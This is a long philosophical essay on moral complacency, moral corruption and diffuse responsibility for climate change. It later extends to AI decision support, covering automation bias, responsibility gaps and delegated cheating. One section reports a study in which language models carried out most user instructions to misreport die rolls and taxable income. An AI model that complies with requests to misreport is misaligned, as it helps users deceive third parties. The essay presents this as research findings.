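People can overestimate themselves by thinking they have done more than they have, or that morality requires less of them than it does. Kawall suspects that most people in the United States and Canada make both mistakes about the environment. Other complacent people never assess themselves. For example, a woman who enjoys a green space near her home hears that developers plan to build on it, but it never occurs to her that she should get involved. Kawall counts her as complacent because she ought to have noticed that she was doing nothing. The commuter may be complacent in the same way, since many drivers have probably never asked themselves whether they do enough about climate change.

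Other failings can look like complacency. A rich woman who gives $1,000 to charity may be absurdly proud of it, but if she plans to give $1,500 next year, she isn't complacent, because she is still trying to do better. An apathetic person doesn't care, so she takes no satisfaction in what she does. A weak-willed person knows she is falling short and feels guilty. Someone who gives up in despair thinks more effort would be useless, whereas a complacent person thinks it is unnecessary.

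The same person can be both complacent and weak-willed. Kawall imagines an office worker who thinks his worst environmental fault is forgetting to recycle his drink cans. He feels slightly guilty but keeps throwing them away. His will is weak because he is so satisfied with the rest of his life that recycling hardly seems urgent.

Hypocrisy differs from complacency because it always involves deception, though a hypocrite may deceive only herself. Kawall takes an example from the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford, in which a shipowner suspects that his ship is unsafe but talks himself out of his doubts and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Kawall calls this hypocritical complacency. If the shipowner had never had doubts, his complacency would have been pure. John Dashwood resembles the shipowner because he knew at the start roughly what he owed. Most commuters are more like the woman who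 never thinks about the green space.

Suppose a commuter has studied the inefficacy argument carefully and accepts it. On Kawall's analysis she isn't complacent, even if the argument is wrong, because she has thought about it responsibly. Another commuter who heard the argument once, liked it and stopped thinking probably is complacent. Since they both believe the same thing, we can't tell whether the belief is true from whether the person who holds it is complacent.

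### When everyone meets the same low standard

Doan (2013) argues in *Climate Change and Complacency* that Kawall's analysis works badly for climate change. Kawall measures people against standards set by a practice, as when a basketball player settles for making 45 per cent of his free throws. But nobody has yet worked out what individuals, companies and governments each owe on climate change, or how their duties fit together. Doan thinks that if complacency requires a settled standard, government leaders and company executives cannot be complacent about climate change.

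Doan imagines an SUV driver who notices that his neighbours have all bought hybrids and solar panels, and does the same. Driving his new hybrid to the farmers' market for organic fruit, he marvels at the negligence of people in an inner-city neighbourhood who let officials put a toxic-waste incinerator near their homes. He has paid attention and met his suburb's standard, but Doan still considers him complacent because he takes for granted that he can do his part by improving his own household. Doan calls this assumption a settled expectation of self-sufficiency. People can keep acting on it after they have stopped believing it, and it leads some to wait for a clear solution to appear.

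Doan distinguishes moral complacency from the denial that the sociologist Kari Norgaard found in Norway. The Norwegians in her study knew and worried about climate change but did not speak up or act. The hybrid-car driver in Doan's example has acted and thinks that is enough.

Kawall could answer part of this objection. He wrote only that practices *often* set the standard, and the hybrid driver may simply have underestimated what morality asks of him. We can also know that we are doing too little without knowing how much would be enough, as when a government spends nothing on flood defences in a city that floods every year. But Doan is right that one driver will struggle to notice a mistake that all his neighbours share. Kawall's remedy, that each person examine her own record more honestly, may not help someone who judges that record by the wrong standard. Doan's account has a weakness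 too. It counts people as complacent whatever they believe or feel about themselves, which makes it harder to say what any one of them has done wrong.

### How people quiet their consciences

The psychologist Albert Bandura proposed the theory of *moral disengagement* to explain how decent people can do harm without feeling bad about it. In his theory, people usually avoid acts they think are wrong because they would condemn themselves for doing them, but they can avoid this self-condemnation by thinking about the act differently. Bandura applied the theory to environmental harm in *Impeding ecological sustainability through selective moral disengagement* (2007).

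The table gives an everyday example of each mechanism and the nearest idea in Gardiner. The matches are rough because Gardiner lists the ideas without defining them.

| Bandura's mechanism | Example | Nearest idea in Gardiner |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying the act by a worthy purpose | "The mine feeds hundreds of families" | Creative myopia |
| Comparing it with something worse | "Other countries emit far more" | Complacency |
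| Using harmless-sounding words | Calling a cleared forest "improved land" | False witness |
| Shifting responsibility to an authority | "The government allows it" | None |
| Spreading responsibility across a group | "Everybody drives" | None |
| Ignoring, minimising or disputing the harm | "The science isn't settled" | Selective attention, unreasonable doubt, delusion |
| Dehumanising the victims | Seeing flood victims as less than fully human | None |
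| Blaming the victims | "They chose to live on a flood plain" | None |

Gardiner's list omits shifting and spreading responsibility, although these are the most tempting excuses for diffuse harms. Bandura's list omits hypocrisy and pandering, which usually involve misleading or flattering other people, whereas he mainly wanted to explain how people avoid condemning themselves.

Of these mechanisms, comparison with something worse comes closest to complacency. The SUV owner can feel virtuous by comparing his car with his neighbour's private plane. But a person can be complacent without using any of them. The woman with the green space, unlike Clifford's shipowner, had no troubled conscience to silence. Bandura's theory therefore fits John Dashwood better than the commuter who has never thought about her car.

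Some of the statements in the table may also be true. The mine may feed hundreds of families. "Everybody drives" is close to a premise of the inefficacy argument, and people can use a true premise to quiet their consciences. We still have to examine the argument to show that they are wrong.

### Preston's objection

People who argue in good faith dislike hearing that they are making excuses, and well-meaning geoengineering researchers become defensive when someone suggests that they only want to avoid cutting emissions. Preston (2013) defended these researchers on these grounds in *Moral Turbulence and Geoengineering*. Leading scientific bodies have called for emissions cuts alongside research, and Preston thinks we should trust scientists who say they want both. Preston accepts that moral corruption is a real danger, but doesn't want it to drive the discussion.

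Gardiner answers that the warning was about the debate, and that researchers' intentions may make little difference. A scientist can propose a study for excellent reasons, and a government can then use it as an excuse. Gardiner has seen no evidence that the warning keeps scientists from talking to ethicists. In his experience, many scientists already worry that their research will make things worse, and the idea of moral corruption helps them express that worry.

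Gardiner's distinction is sensible, but others do not always observe it. The news item *Climate engineering risks "moral corruption"* quotes a Professor Hamilton as saying "geoengineering research may be a form of moral corruption". A researcher who reads this will understandably feel accused.

### Can anyone test the charge?

Preston's objection concerns tact and trust, but there is also a problem of evidence, because someone who suspects moral corruption everywhere can explain away every opponent. Gardiner sometimes comes close to doing this. In a footnote he says that some scientists who stay out of the debate for fear of the accusation may be using a misreading of his argument as "a convenient scapegoat". Elsewhere he suggests that moral corruption may be why some people picture climate change as a minor loss to its victims. He may be right about some of them. But if people's objections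 to the diagnosis count as further signs of corruption, nothing they say could count against it.

Carr and Preston (2017), in *Skewed vulnerabilities and moral corruption in global perspectives on climate engineering*, interviewed people from vulnerable populations and found that some of their concerns resembled those of ethicists. The interviewees also described ways climate engineering could compound existing injustices. Their answers suggest that people outside academic philosophy share the worry, but they don't show whether supporters of geoengineering are reasoning badly.

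Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay ran a more direct test in *Solution Aversion* (2014), keeping the evidence the same and changing how unwelcome its consequences were. Americans read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, together with a proposed policy. Among Republicans, 55 per cent agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy relied on the free market, but only 22 per cent did when it relied on government regulation. Democrats' answers hardly changed. The policy had no bearing on how fast the planet would warm, so this looks like the kind of distortion Gardiner describes. More charitably, Republicans may have taken the call for regulation as a sign that the author was partisan, and it can be reasonable to trust a partisan less.

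We can also test one person at a time by asking whether she accepts an argument when it doesn't suit her. Suppose the commuter says that her emissions are too small to hurt anybody. The owner of a small factory upstream of her house says the same about its waste in the river, and she is outraged. She may be able to point to a relevant difference, for example that the river is small and the factory's waste makes particular people ill. If she can't, and still excuses only herself, we have some evidence that convenience is shaping her judgement. Even then, she might be right about her own emissions and mistaken in blaming the factory.

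## Do people behave worse when responsibility is spread or handed to a machine?

Economists and psychologists can test hundreds of people by offering them an excuse for acting selfishly and counting how many take it. In some experiments, people can avoid finding out whom they hurt. In others, they share a decision with a group or leave it to a machine. Most of these excuses make people behave worse, but that doesn't always mean people are deceiving themselves, because some of the excuses are true.

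### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang gave one player, the "dictator", a choice between two ways of sharing money with a stranger. One paid the dictator $6 and the stranger $1, and the other paid them $5 each. Of 19 dictators, 14 chose the even split.

Another 32 dictators knew their own payoffs but not the stranger's. There was an even chance that A gave the stranger $1 and B gave $5, as before, and an even chance that the amounts were swapped. Dictators could find out which by clicking a button for free, but 14 never did. Half of the 32 were playing the original game, and only 6 of those 16 chose the fair split.

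Each dictator alone decided what the stranger got, so none could claim that her choice made no difference. Many people will apparently give up a dollar to avoid knowingly hurting a stranger, but would rather not know whether their choice hurts one. This looks like Gardiner's selective attention on a very small scale.

The result has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind version designed to rule out other explanations. A 2023 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* pooled 33,603 decisions from experiments of this kind. Forty per cent of participants avoided learning the consequences of their choices, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when experimenters told participants the consequences.

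But much of this ignorance is passive. In 2014 the economist Zachary Grossman found that 45 per cent of dictators stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the stranger's payoff. The share fell to 25 per cent when they had to click either way, and to 3 per cent when they had to click to avoid learning it. Perhaps most of the 45 per cent hadn't bothered to click, like Kawall's woman who never thinks about the green space. Or perhaps people find it harder to think of themselves as fair after clicking to avoid the information.

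### Sharing the choice

*Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a blog post about the experiment, describes another version of the game in which two dictators decided for one stranger. If both dictators chose A, they got $6 each and the stranger got $1. If either chose B, everyone got $5. In this version, 13 of 20 dictators chose A, compared with 5 of the 19 who decided alone.

Alice's choice often changes nothing, but this does not give her the commuter's excuse. Even if she correctly believes that she may not affect the outcome, she has no reason to be more selfish, because that possibility reduces her gain and Cindy's loss in the same proportion. If Bob chooses B, Alice's choosing A does Cindy no harm and earns Alice nothing. If Bob chooses A, her choosing A costs Cindy $4 and earns Alice $1, the same exchange she would face alone. (It also earns Bob $1, but few people would take $4 from Cindy for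 that.)

This makes the result good evidence for *diffusion of responsibility*, the idea that people feel less bound by their standards when others share the decision. Alice could have protected Cindy by herself, but nobody could any longer blame the outcome on her alone. The samples were small, however, and this version deserves less confidence than the one with the button.

### Mice and markets

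Armin Falk and Nora Szech ran an experiment in 2013 in which they offered students €10 to let a laboratory gas a healthy young mouse. Of the 124 students who decided alone, 46 per cent took the money. Others traded in a market, where a buyer and a seller bargained over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. In markets with one buyer and one seller, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less, and in larger markets 76 per cent were.

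Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Sharing responsibility with a trading partner could explain this, but so could seeing other people trade or haggling over a price.

A simpler explanation is also possible, because the traders made their decisions repeatedly, whereas the students who decided alone did so once. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later reproduced the original difference but found that it came from the repetition and that market trading itself did not make people less moral. In a separate project in 2023, research teams submitted designs for testing whether competition harms moral behaviour, and the organisers ran 45 of them with 18,123 participants. On average, competition did harm moral behaviour, but the effect was small. The mouse markets are therefore weak evidence that people behave worse because a market spreads responsibility.

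### Eight people and eight mice

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, isolated the effect of a group more carefully. A person is *pivotal* when the outcome depends on her choice. They compared 124 students who each decided whether one mouse would be killed with 128 students in groups of eight, each group with eight mice. Every student who agreed to the killing got €10, whatever the others did, but in a group, one student's agreement was enough to kill all eight mice.

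Significantly more students took the money in groups than alone. Every group contained at least one who did, so all 128 mice died.

Were the students in groups fooling themselves? Suppose each of them was as likely to take the money as the students who decided alone in 2013. A student who refuses saves the mice only if the other seven all refuse as well, and the chance of that is

0.54⁷ ≈ 0.013, or about 1 in 75.

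Since eight mice are at stake, her refusal saves 8 × 0.013 ≈ 0.11 of a mouse on average. A student who decides alone gives up €10 to save one mouse. In a group, the same €10 saves only about a tenth of a mouse, which works out to more than €90 per mouse. The actual price was higher, because more than 46 per cent of students in groups took the money. A student could therefore value mice equally in both situations and still refuse the money when alone but take it in a group.

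The students' own estimates fit this explanation. Students who thought it less likely that all the others had refused were more likely to take the money. People could invent such beliefs afterwards to excuse themselves, so Falk and colleagues ran a similar experiment and asked uninvolved people to predict the choices. In this experiment, students chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation for children with cancer. The spectators, who had nothing to excuse, gave very similar estimates.

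The charity experiment also confirmed that people were more selfish in groups. In a version where they chose one after another, hardly anyone gave up the money once an earlier player had taken it. By then, giving it up could no longer secure the donation.

Alice and the students in groups therefore behaved similarly, but apparently for different reasons. Relative to her own gain, Alice's choice mattered as much as it would have if she had been alone. The students kept their €10 whatever happened, while their power to prevent the killing almost disappeared. Some students may also have felt less guilty, but we don't need that to explain Falk and colleagues' results.

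Each student was right that the others would probably take the money, partly because everyone was reasoning in this way, but being right did not make the result any better for the mice. The inefficacy problem has the same structure. The experiment shows that people act on the argument, but not whether the argument justifies what they do.

### How much do these experiments show about real life?

The stakes were small, and most of the subjects were students. The mice were "surplus" animals that the laboratory would have killed anyway, so each student who refused when deciding alone saved a mouse, though students learned this only afterwards. In one respect the experiment was harsher than ordinary life, because everyone watched a video of mice being gassed before deciding, whereas drivers are not shown the floods their petrol will contribute to.

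The mouse experiment differs from climate change in its stakes, but the difference in rules matters more. In the experiment, one selfish person made the other seven people's restraint futile. One motorist's driving does not undo the emissions another has avoided, and philosophers still dispute whether refraining from a car trip is futile at all.

Whether spreading responsibility makes the outcome worse depends a great deal on how many people have to act well. In 2020, researchers examined security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in about nine in ten, and someone was more likely to help when more people were present. Each person in a large crowd may still have been less likely to help than she would have been alone, but a crowd contains more possible helpers, and a victim may need only one.

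### Kaas's technological storm

A student in a group of eight had good reason to doubt that refusing would help. Someone who makes decisions with the help of artificial intelligence (AI) usually has no such reason, since she can often overrule the machine. The philosopher Marten Kaas thinks she may still give up responsibility. In *The perfect technological storm* (2024), he borrows Gardiner's image and argues that three problems together make people complacent about AI: they can't see how it works, they trust it too much, and they find it hard to say who is responsible for the result.

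A doctor might use software that marks a shadow on a scan as harmless. The software is *opaque* if she cannot find out why. A colleague could explain that the shadow has smooth edges, and she could check that herself. With opaque software, she can only compare its result with her own judgment.

People also tend to rely on automated advice more than they should, which psychologists call *automation bias*. A doctor who uses software to check scans may accept its answer even though she sees something suspicious, or stop looking closely because it found nothing.

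If the patient turns out to have cancer, it is also hard to decide who is responsible for the error. The doctor signed the report, the hospital bought the software, and the manufacturer trained it on other hospitals' scans, but none of them chose the error.

These problems can make one another worse. If the doctor cannot check the software's reasons, she has to judge it by its record, and a good record encourages her to trust it. The more she trusts it, the less she checks, so she notices fewer of its mistakes and her trust grows. Once she no longer forms an opinion of her own, the decision may hardly feel like hers. And if she expects somebody else to take the blame, she has less reason to insist on software she can understand.

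Kaas's storm differs from Gardiner's, which involves people who profit by passing burdens on to later generations and who cannot solve the problem alone. Later generations play no part in Kaas's argument. The doctor's patient is alive now, and a second look at the scan could save her, so the inefficacy argument does not excuse the doctor. This makes abdication easier to criticise than the commuter's drive, but it also means that we can learn little about the commuter from evidence about the doctor.

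### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how people behave when a machine can do something wrong for them. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned 1 to 6 cents per roll depending on the number they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Other researchers have found that cheating in this task predicts dishonesty elsewhere, such as dodging fares on public transport.

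In the first study, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it. In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were nearly identical.

| How participants reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | 75% |
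| Chose example data from which the machine would learn | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

People cheated most when they could get the machine to lie without telling it how. Köbis and colleagues had expected this, but they had not expected honesty to fall from 95 to 75 per cent among people who had to spell out every lie. The dial had seven positions, which may have led people to choose a middle setting, so the dial could explain part of the drop.

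Opacity matters here, but in a different way than in Kaas's example. A separate group of people mostly predicted correctly how a machine trained on each set of examples would behave, so participants who chose the dishonest examples probably knew what they would get. They did not have to ask for it openly. They had not been lulled into trusting the machine, and in that respect they resemble John Dashwood more than the inattentive doctor.

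It is also unclear how much of this depended on handing the task to a machine rather than a person. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human assistant and a language model. They asked for cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they requested more of it from the machine. A tax experiment found a small difference. Participants earned money and had to report it, knowing that 35 per cent of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a human assistant to declare 85 per cent of their income and a machine to declare 83 per cent.

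Human assistants obeyed instructions to cheat fully only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The language models obeyed about 60 per cent of such instructions in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting added to the end of the user's instruction. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are old by late 2026, so these percentages are a poor guide to what current systems would do.

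Still, the comparison points to one way that delegating to machines can make things worse even if nobody's conscience changes. A manager who wants to cheat through an employee has to find one who will agree. A compliant machine removes that obstacle, and can do so for thousands of managers at once.

Köbis and colleagues also asked participants how they felt about delegating, but found no clear pattern. So although vague instructions went with more cheating, we don't know whether the cheaters felt less responsible, as Kaas's argument implies they would. Seventy-four per cent of participants said they would prefer to do such tasks themselves in future.

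### Do people hand over responsibility, or only trust too much?

The evidence for automation bias is stronger. The 2026 article *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* describes an experiment in which 28 trained pathologists, working under time pressure, sometimes dropped their own correct assessments because an AI system gave them a wrong one. The experimenters put the rate of such reversals at 7 per cent. The AI also improved the pathologists' overall performance, so working without it would have caused other errors.

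In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with help from a language model. Those who received sound advice throughout scored about 85 per cent, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73 per cent. The course evidently did not protect the second group from the errors. But the trial did not test bad advice from a respected colleague, which might also have lowered their scores.

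Neither experiment shows that doctors gave up responsibility. A pathologist who changes her mind because of the software has misjudged how far to trust it, but she may still regard the diagnosis as entirely her own. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians said that they remained accountable even though they did not fully control the AI. But people who say this in an interview may behave differently when they are busy.

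Doctors can also follow a machine for reasons other than trust. *Why care resists coding* cites the researchers Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, who suggest that clinicians may rely on AI to avoid legal liability. A doctor who fears having to explain to a court why she ignored the software may follow it even when she doubts it. She has thought about her responsibility and is knowingly avoiding it. A more transparent system would not remove the temptation to do so.

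A few experiments have directly measured how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw an automated system felt less responsible for a crash when decision support had restricted them to one action. That fits Kaas's prediction, but those people also had less choice so, as with the mice, they may have felt less responsible because they were.

Onlookers do not seem especially willing to let people shift blame onto AI. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged how responsibility for a selfish decision was divided between an adviser and the person who followed the advice. On a scale where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the adviser, human advisers averaged 37.8 and AI advisers 35.7, a tiny difference. Participants punished the person who followed the advice equally in both cases. *AI-Induced Human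 Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that when a team made a morally serious mistake, people held a human member *more* responsible if her partner was an AI than if it was another person.

So Kaas has good evidence for overtrust but much less that overtrust leads people to abdicate responsibility. The findings about onlookers count against the idea that people generally stop holding others responsible, though they don't show how the doctor sees her own part.

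### Does AI leave a gap in responsibility?

Some philosophers think that in some cases nobody is to blame. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) traces the idea of a *responsibility gap* to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that learning machines can act in ways that nobody controls enough to be responsible for. If a self-driving car swerves and kills a cyclist, the car cannot deserve blame, and the people who built and used it could not have predicted or prevented the swerve.

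This creates a difficulty for Kaas. If nobody is responsible for an error, the doctor who says "it wasn't my responsibility" is right, and she hasn't abdicated anything. Confusion over responsibility leads to complacency only when somebody is still responsible but finds it easy to think they aren't. Kaas therefore has more in common with people who deny the gap than one might expect.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues against the responsibility gap on the grounds that losing control of an event does not excuse someone who knowingly set it in motion. In one example, a man with epilepsy has a seizure while driving and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car at that moment, but we still hold him responsible because he knew the risk and chose to drive. The chapter applies the same reasoning to a commander who uses an autonomous weapon. She cannot predict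 which building it will hit, but she knows, or ought to know, that it may kill civilians.

The reply works well for the commander but is less convincing for the owner of a self-driving car, to whom the chapter also applies it. The man with epilepsy makes the road more dangerous by driving. If an automated car crashes less often than its owner would, she makes the road safer by using it, so it seems harsh to blame her when it eventually hits someone. We could hold her answerable for the accident, meaning that she owes the victim an explanation and perhaps compensation, without thinking she did anything wrong.

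The comparison also assumes that the user chose the technology. A nurse whose hospital requires her to use a triage system has chosen much less than the man who gets into his car. Her responsibility may be limited to reporting errors and speaking up when the system's advice looks wrong, while the managers who imposed the system are responsible for that choice. The chapter allows that a real gap in responsibility could remain when the harm was unforeseeable. This exception may apply more often if people give systems broader goals and let them find their own methods, although people can foresee the risk that such a system will do something they haven't thought of.

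Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist but denies that AI makes our situation significantly new or worse. In Gogoshin's view, our practices of blame and praise were already deeply flawed, and we should worry more about the people and agendas behind AI than about whether anyone can be blamed for a machine's error. A recent AIhub column makes the related complaint that when a company attributes a failure to its system's "autonomous nature", it draws attention away from the people who trained the system, set its permissions and decided to deploy it. Such wording could make it seem that no one is responsible when someone is.

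### Does it matter whether machines have judgment?

Kaas's argument starts from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's distinction between *reckoning* and *judgment*. Reckoning is calculation, which Moser et al. (2021), following Smith, describe as the kind of rationality present-day computers are capable of. Judgment also requires ethical commitment and responsible action. Kaas thinks machines are very good at reckoning but lack judgment, so people who leave serious decisions to them are relying on judgment the machines don't have.

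By late 2026, this premise is harder to take for granted. AI systems complete software tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Smith's defenders can reply that none of this shows a machine cares whether it gets things right. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* similarly argues that AI in medicine lacks the consciousness and moral sensitivity that responsibility requires. Better performance cannot settle this dispute, which is about whether AI has these qualities.

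Kaas doesn't need to settle this question to explain how people become complacent. Automation bias doesn't depend on machines being stupid, and a system that is nearly always right gives people even less practice at catching its mistakes. He also doesn't need to settle it to show that the doctor retains some responsibility. She would retain some even if she delegated to a human colleague with excellent judgment, since she would still have to choose the colleague carefully and act on obvious signs of a mistake. In *Implementing machine ethics* (2022), Kaas even argued that we should try to raise ethical machines, which might sometimes make morally better decisions.

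The premise matters much more to how far the doctor should defer. Suppose the software is more accurate than she is, including when they disagree. If she overrules it whenever she feels confident, more of her patients will come to harm. Her confidence may also be complacency in Kawall's sense, because she is overestimating how well she does her job. Taking responsibility could then mean accepting the software's answer most of the time, while finding out which kinds of scan it gets wrong and checking those herself.

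## Have our ideas of responsibility failed, or our institutions?

Andreas Matthias feared that nobody would be responsible for what learning machines do. Twelve years earlier, the environmental philosopher Dale Jamieson had similarly warned in *Ethics, Public Policy, and Global Warming* (1992) that "the global environment may be destroyed, yet no one will be responsible".

Jamieson thinks our values developed in thinly populated societies with simple technology and seemingly unlimited land. They include an idea of responsibility that suits harms with an obvious culprit and a nearby victim. Climate change doesn't fit that idea, so many people fail to see it as an urgent moral problem. Jamieson concluded that we need new values. Gardiner agrees that existing practices fail to get a grip on responsibility for the climate, and calls this the *grasping problem*. But he suspects the problem lies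 more in our motives and institutions than in our concepts.

If Jamieson is right, the commuter may feel innocent because the morality she learned gives her no clear way to think about her drive, whereas Gardiner's view implies that she already has the ideas she needs. Gardiner also worries that affluent people who treat climate responsibility as a special philosophical puzzle may be giving in to moral corruption.

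### From a stolen bicycle to the climate

Jamieson's best-known argument, about a bicycle, appears in *The Moral and Political Challenges of Climate Change* (2006). He describes a "paradigm moral problem", in which one person intentionally harms another, both people and the harm are identifiable, and all of them are close together in time and space. He then changes these features, borrowing some of his examples from a 1975 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover.

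| Case | What happens | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jack steals Jill's bicycle | Nothing, since this is the paradigm |
| 2 | Jack and other strangers, acting separately, each take one part of Jill's bicycle until it is gone | Many people cause the harm |
| 3 | Jack takes one part from each of many bicycles, including Jill's | Many people suffer the harm |
| 4 | Jack orders a used bicycle from a shop, which sets off a chain of events that costs Jill hers on another continent | The harm is far away and indirect |
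| 5 | Jack uses up materials that bicycle makers need, so Jill, who lives centuries later, can never have one | The harm comes much later |
| 6 | Jack and many strangers, acting separately, set off events that leave many future people in another part of the world without bicycles | All of the above |

Jamieson thinks Cases 2 to 5 still look like moral problems, but less clearly than Case 1. Case 6 looks even less like one, and to some people it may not look like one at all. We can't easily identify who did the harm, who suffered it or how the harm came about, so we don't know whom to blame. Jamieson thinks climate change has much the same structure, although he grants that its victims will lose far more than the chance to own a bicycle.

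The series changes Jack's intentions as well as his distance from Jill. In Cases 2 and 3, he is still a thief, because taking the bell off someone's bicycle is wrong whether or not a stranger takes the wheels. In Cases 4 and 5, he steals nothing and probably has no idea that he will hurt anybody. If he hired a thief online to take Jill's bicycle on another continent, the distance would hardly excuse him. Jack's ignorance may explain much of why Case 6 strikes us as innocent, and a commuter who reads the news cannot claim the same ignorance.

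It is also unclear how most people respond to the series. In a note to *Climate Change, Responsibility, and Justice* (2010), Jamieson admits he assumes that a problem feels less urgent the less it resembles the paradigm, and says this assumption deserves investigation.

### George's fireworks

Gardiner answered Jamieson in *Is no one responsible for global environmental tragedy?* (2011). He thinks Case 6 leaves out much of what makes climate change a serious wrong. Kingston, in *Climate Change as a three part ethical problem*, lists four differences that Gardiner finds between them:

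- Jack deprives future people of a benefit, and living without a bicycle may be only a nuisance. Climate change does people more obvious harm.
- We don't know why Jack and the others acted, so they may have had excellent reasons. Many of the emissions of rich people pay for luxuries that nobody needs for a good life.
- The victims in Case 6 all live far away and in the future. Climate change is already hurting people in the countries that emit heavily, for example through extreme weather in Europe and North America.
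- Jack and the others are strangers acting independently. The citizens of rich countries have kept up a consistent pattern of high emissions, even though their governments have pledged to change it.

Gardiner offers a different story. George and his friends like to hold big firework displays over a river. Burning debris falls mostly on the poorer neighbourhoods on the other side and could set houses on fire. George and his friends know this. They keep saying they will hold smaller displays, buy safer fireworks or give money to the fire department across the river, but they never do, and the displays get bigger. They could enjoy other things, but they are used to fireworks.

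We can criticise George without a new theory of responsibility. Kingston agrees that Case 6 makes climate change look too harmless, but thinks the fireworks case distorts it in the opposite direction. People burn fossil fuels in almost every part of the economy, and many have built their lives around doing so. Many of the people threatened by climate change are also significant emitters, whereas George's neighbours are only victims. The debris from his fireworks also lands at once, unlike most harm from emissions. The case fits a Sunday drive for fun better than a trip to work.

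Gardiner left out the delay on purpose because he thinks it should make no moral difference. Someone who plants a bomb under a school is guilty whether it goes off in a hundred seconds or a hundred years. Kingston replies that if the delay makes no difference, Gardiner could have included it in the story without weakening our reaction. A delay may matter more when the harm is a side effect than when someone means to kill, in which case the bomb example doesn't settle George's case.

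Kingston then tries to repair the story. The fireworks now leave a toxic residue that builds up over generations and might one day make the whole city uninhabitable. Much of the residue dates from before anyone knew the danger. People have come to depend on fireworks for travel, building and business, and those across the river let some off too. This version matches climate change much better, but so closely that we are likely to react to it exactly as we already react to climate change, so we cannot learn anything new from it.

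A smaller change to Case 6 is more useful. Suppose the future people lose their houses to fire instead of never having bicycles. The outcome now looks terrible, and it seems obvious that somebody ought to prevent it. But we may still find it hard to say what Jack, as one of millions, did wrong. Gardiner's first difference therefore helps show that climate change is a grave moral problem, but it helps much less to show what any one person owes.

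Jamieson replied in *Jack, Jill, and Jane in a Perfect Moral Storm* (2013). According to Gardiner, Jamieson treats their dispute as partly empirical, and asks whether most people see their own contributions to climate change as more like Jack's behaviour in Case 6 or more like George's. He thinks people obviously don't see themselves as throwing fireworks over poor parts of town, and that they see the harm as "just a consequence" of getting on with their lives.

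Jamieson is probably right about how people see their own driving, but there is some evidence against the broader claim that they see no moral problem at all. Kingston calculates from Ezra Markowitz's data on American undergraduates that, among those who believed human activity affects the climate, 23 per cent said climate change was not an ethical or moral issue. That is a sizeable minority, but we would expect a larger one if our moral concepts could not handle such a problem. The students may be unusual, though, and it is easier to call something a moral issue in a survey than to feel that one must act on it.

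Gardiner also answers that if people do think of climate change like the lost bicycles, this "may itself be a sign of moral corruption". He may be right, but this answer again lets him explain away disagreement. He argues more convincingly that we need to know why people see their emissions as innocent, since a poor concept of responsibility is only one possible cause.

### Can someone understand a duty and not care?

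Part of the disagreement comes from *metaethics*, the study of what moral judgements are and how they work. *Internalism* about moral motivation is the view that anyone who really appreciates a moral reason will be motivated to act on it. According to *externalism*, a person can see exactly why an act is wrong and feel no inclination to avoid it.

Suppose the commuter says, "I know I ought to drive less, but I just don't care." An internalist will suspect that she doesn't really know it, or is repeating what she has heard. An externalist can take her at her word. Jamieson is an internalist, so when people are unmoved by climate change, he infers that they have failed to understand something, and he blames their concepts. Gardiner takes externalism seriously. If externalism is right, people may understand the problem fully and still do nothing, in which case they need to become better people,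 and their concepts may be fine.

Internalism supports Jamieson less than this suggests. Most internalists accept that people can have a motive and still act on a stronger one, as when a smoker sincerely wants to quit but lights another cigarette. So inaction alone doesn't show that someone has failed to grasp a reason to act. The Norwegians in Kari Norgaard's study worried about climate change but did not act on it, and they seem to have understood the reason to do so fairly well.

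Someone who feels no pull at all may have failed to apply a concept she already has. A shopper who absent-mindedly walks out with a newspaper she hasn't paid for knows what theft is but hasn't noticed what she is doing. Many drivers may be in the same position.

Externalism implies only that people's failure to act doesn't show that they fail to understand. It doesn't prove Gardiner right, because people could be badly motivated and also lack the right concepts.

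### The missing police of Albany

Gardiner's other explanation of the grasping problem draws on political theory rather than metaethics. It starts from the old idea that governments are legitimate because, and to the extent that, citizens delegate some of their responsibilities and powers to them. Governments then act in citizens' names to solve problems that individuals would handle badly or could not handle at all. This *delegated responsibility* implies that citizens may have to take up their duties again if the institutions fail.

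To show how this would work, Gardiner imagines that all the police in upstate New York resign and law and order disappears from the streets of Albany. The city and state governments should deal with it, and if they can't, the federal government should. If they all fail, the rest of the country is still not off the hook. Gardiner thinks each citizen would then have several duties, in order of priority:

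1. Above all, she should try to get the existing institutions to do their job. If that turns out to be hopeless, she should help to set up new ones.
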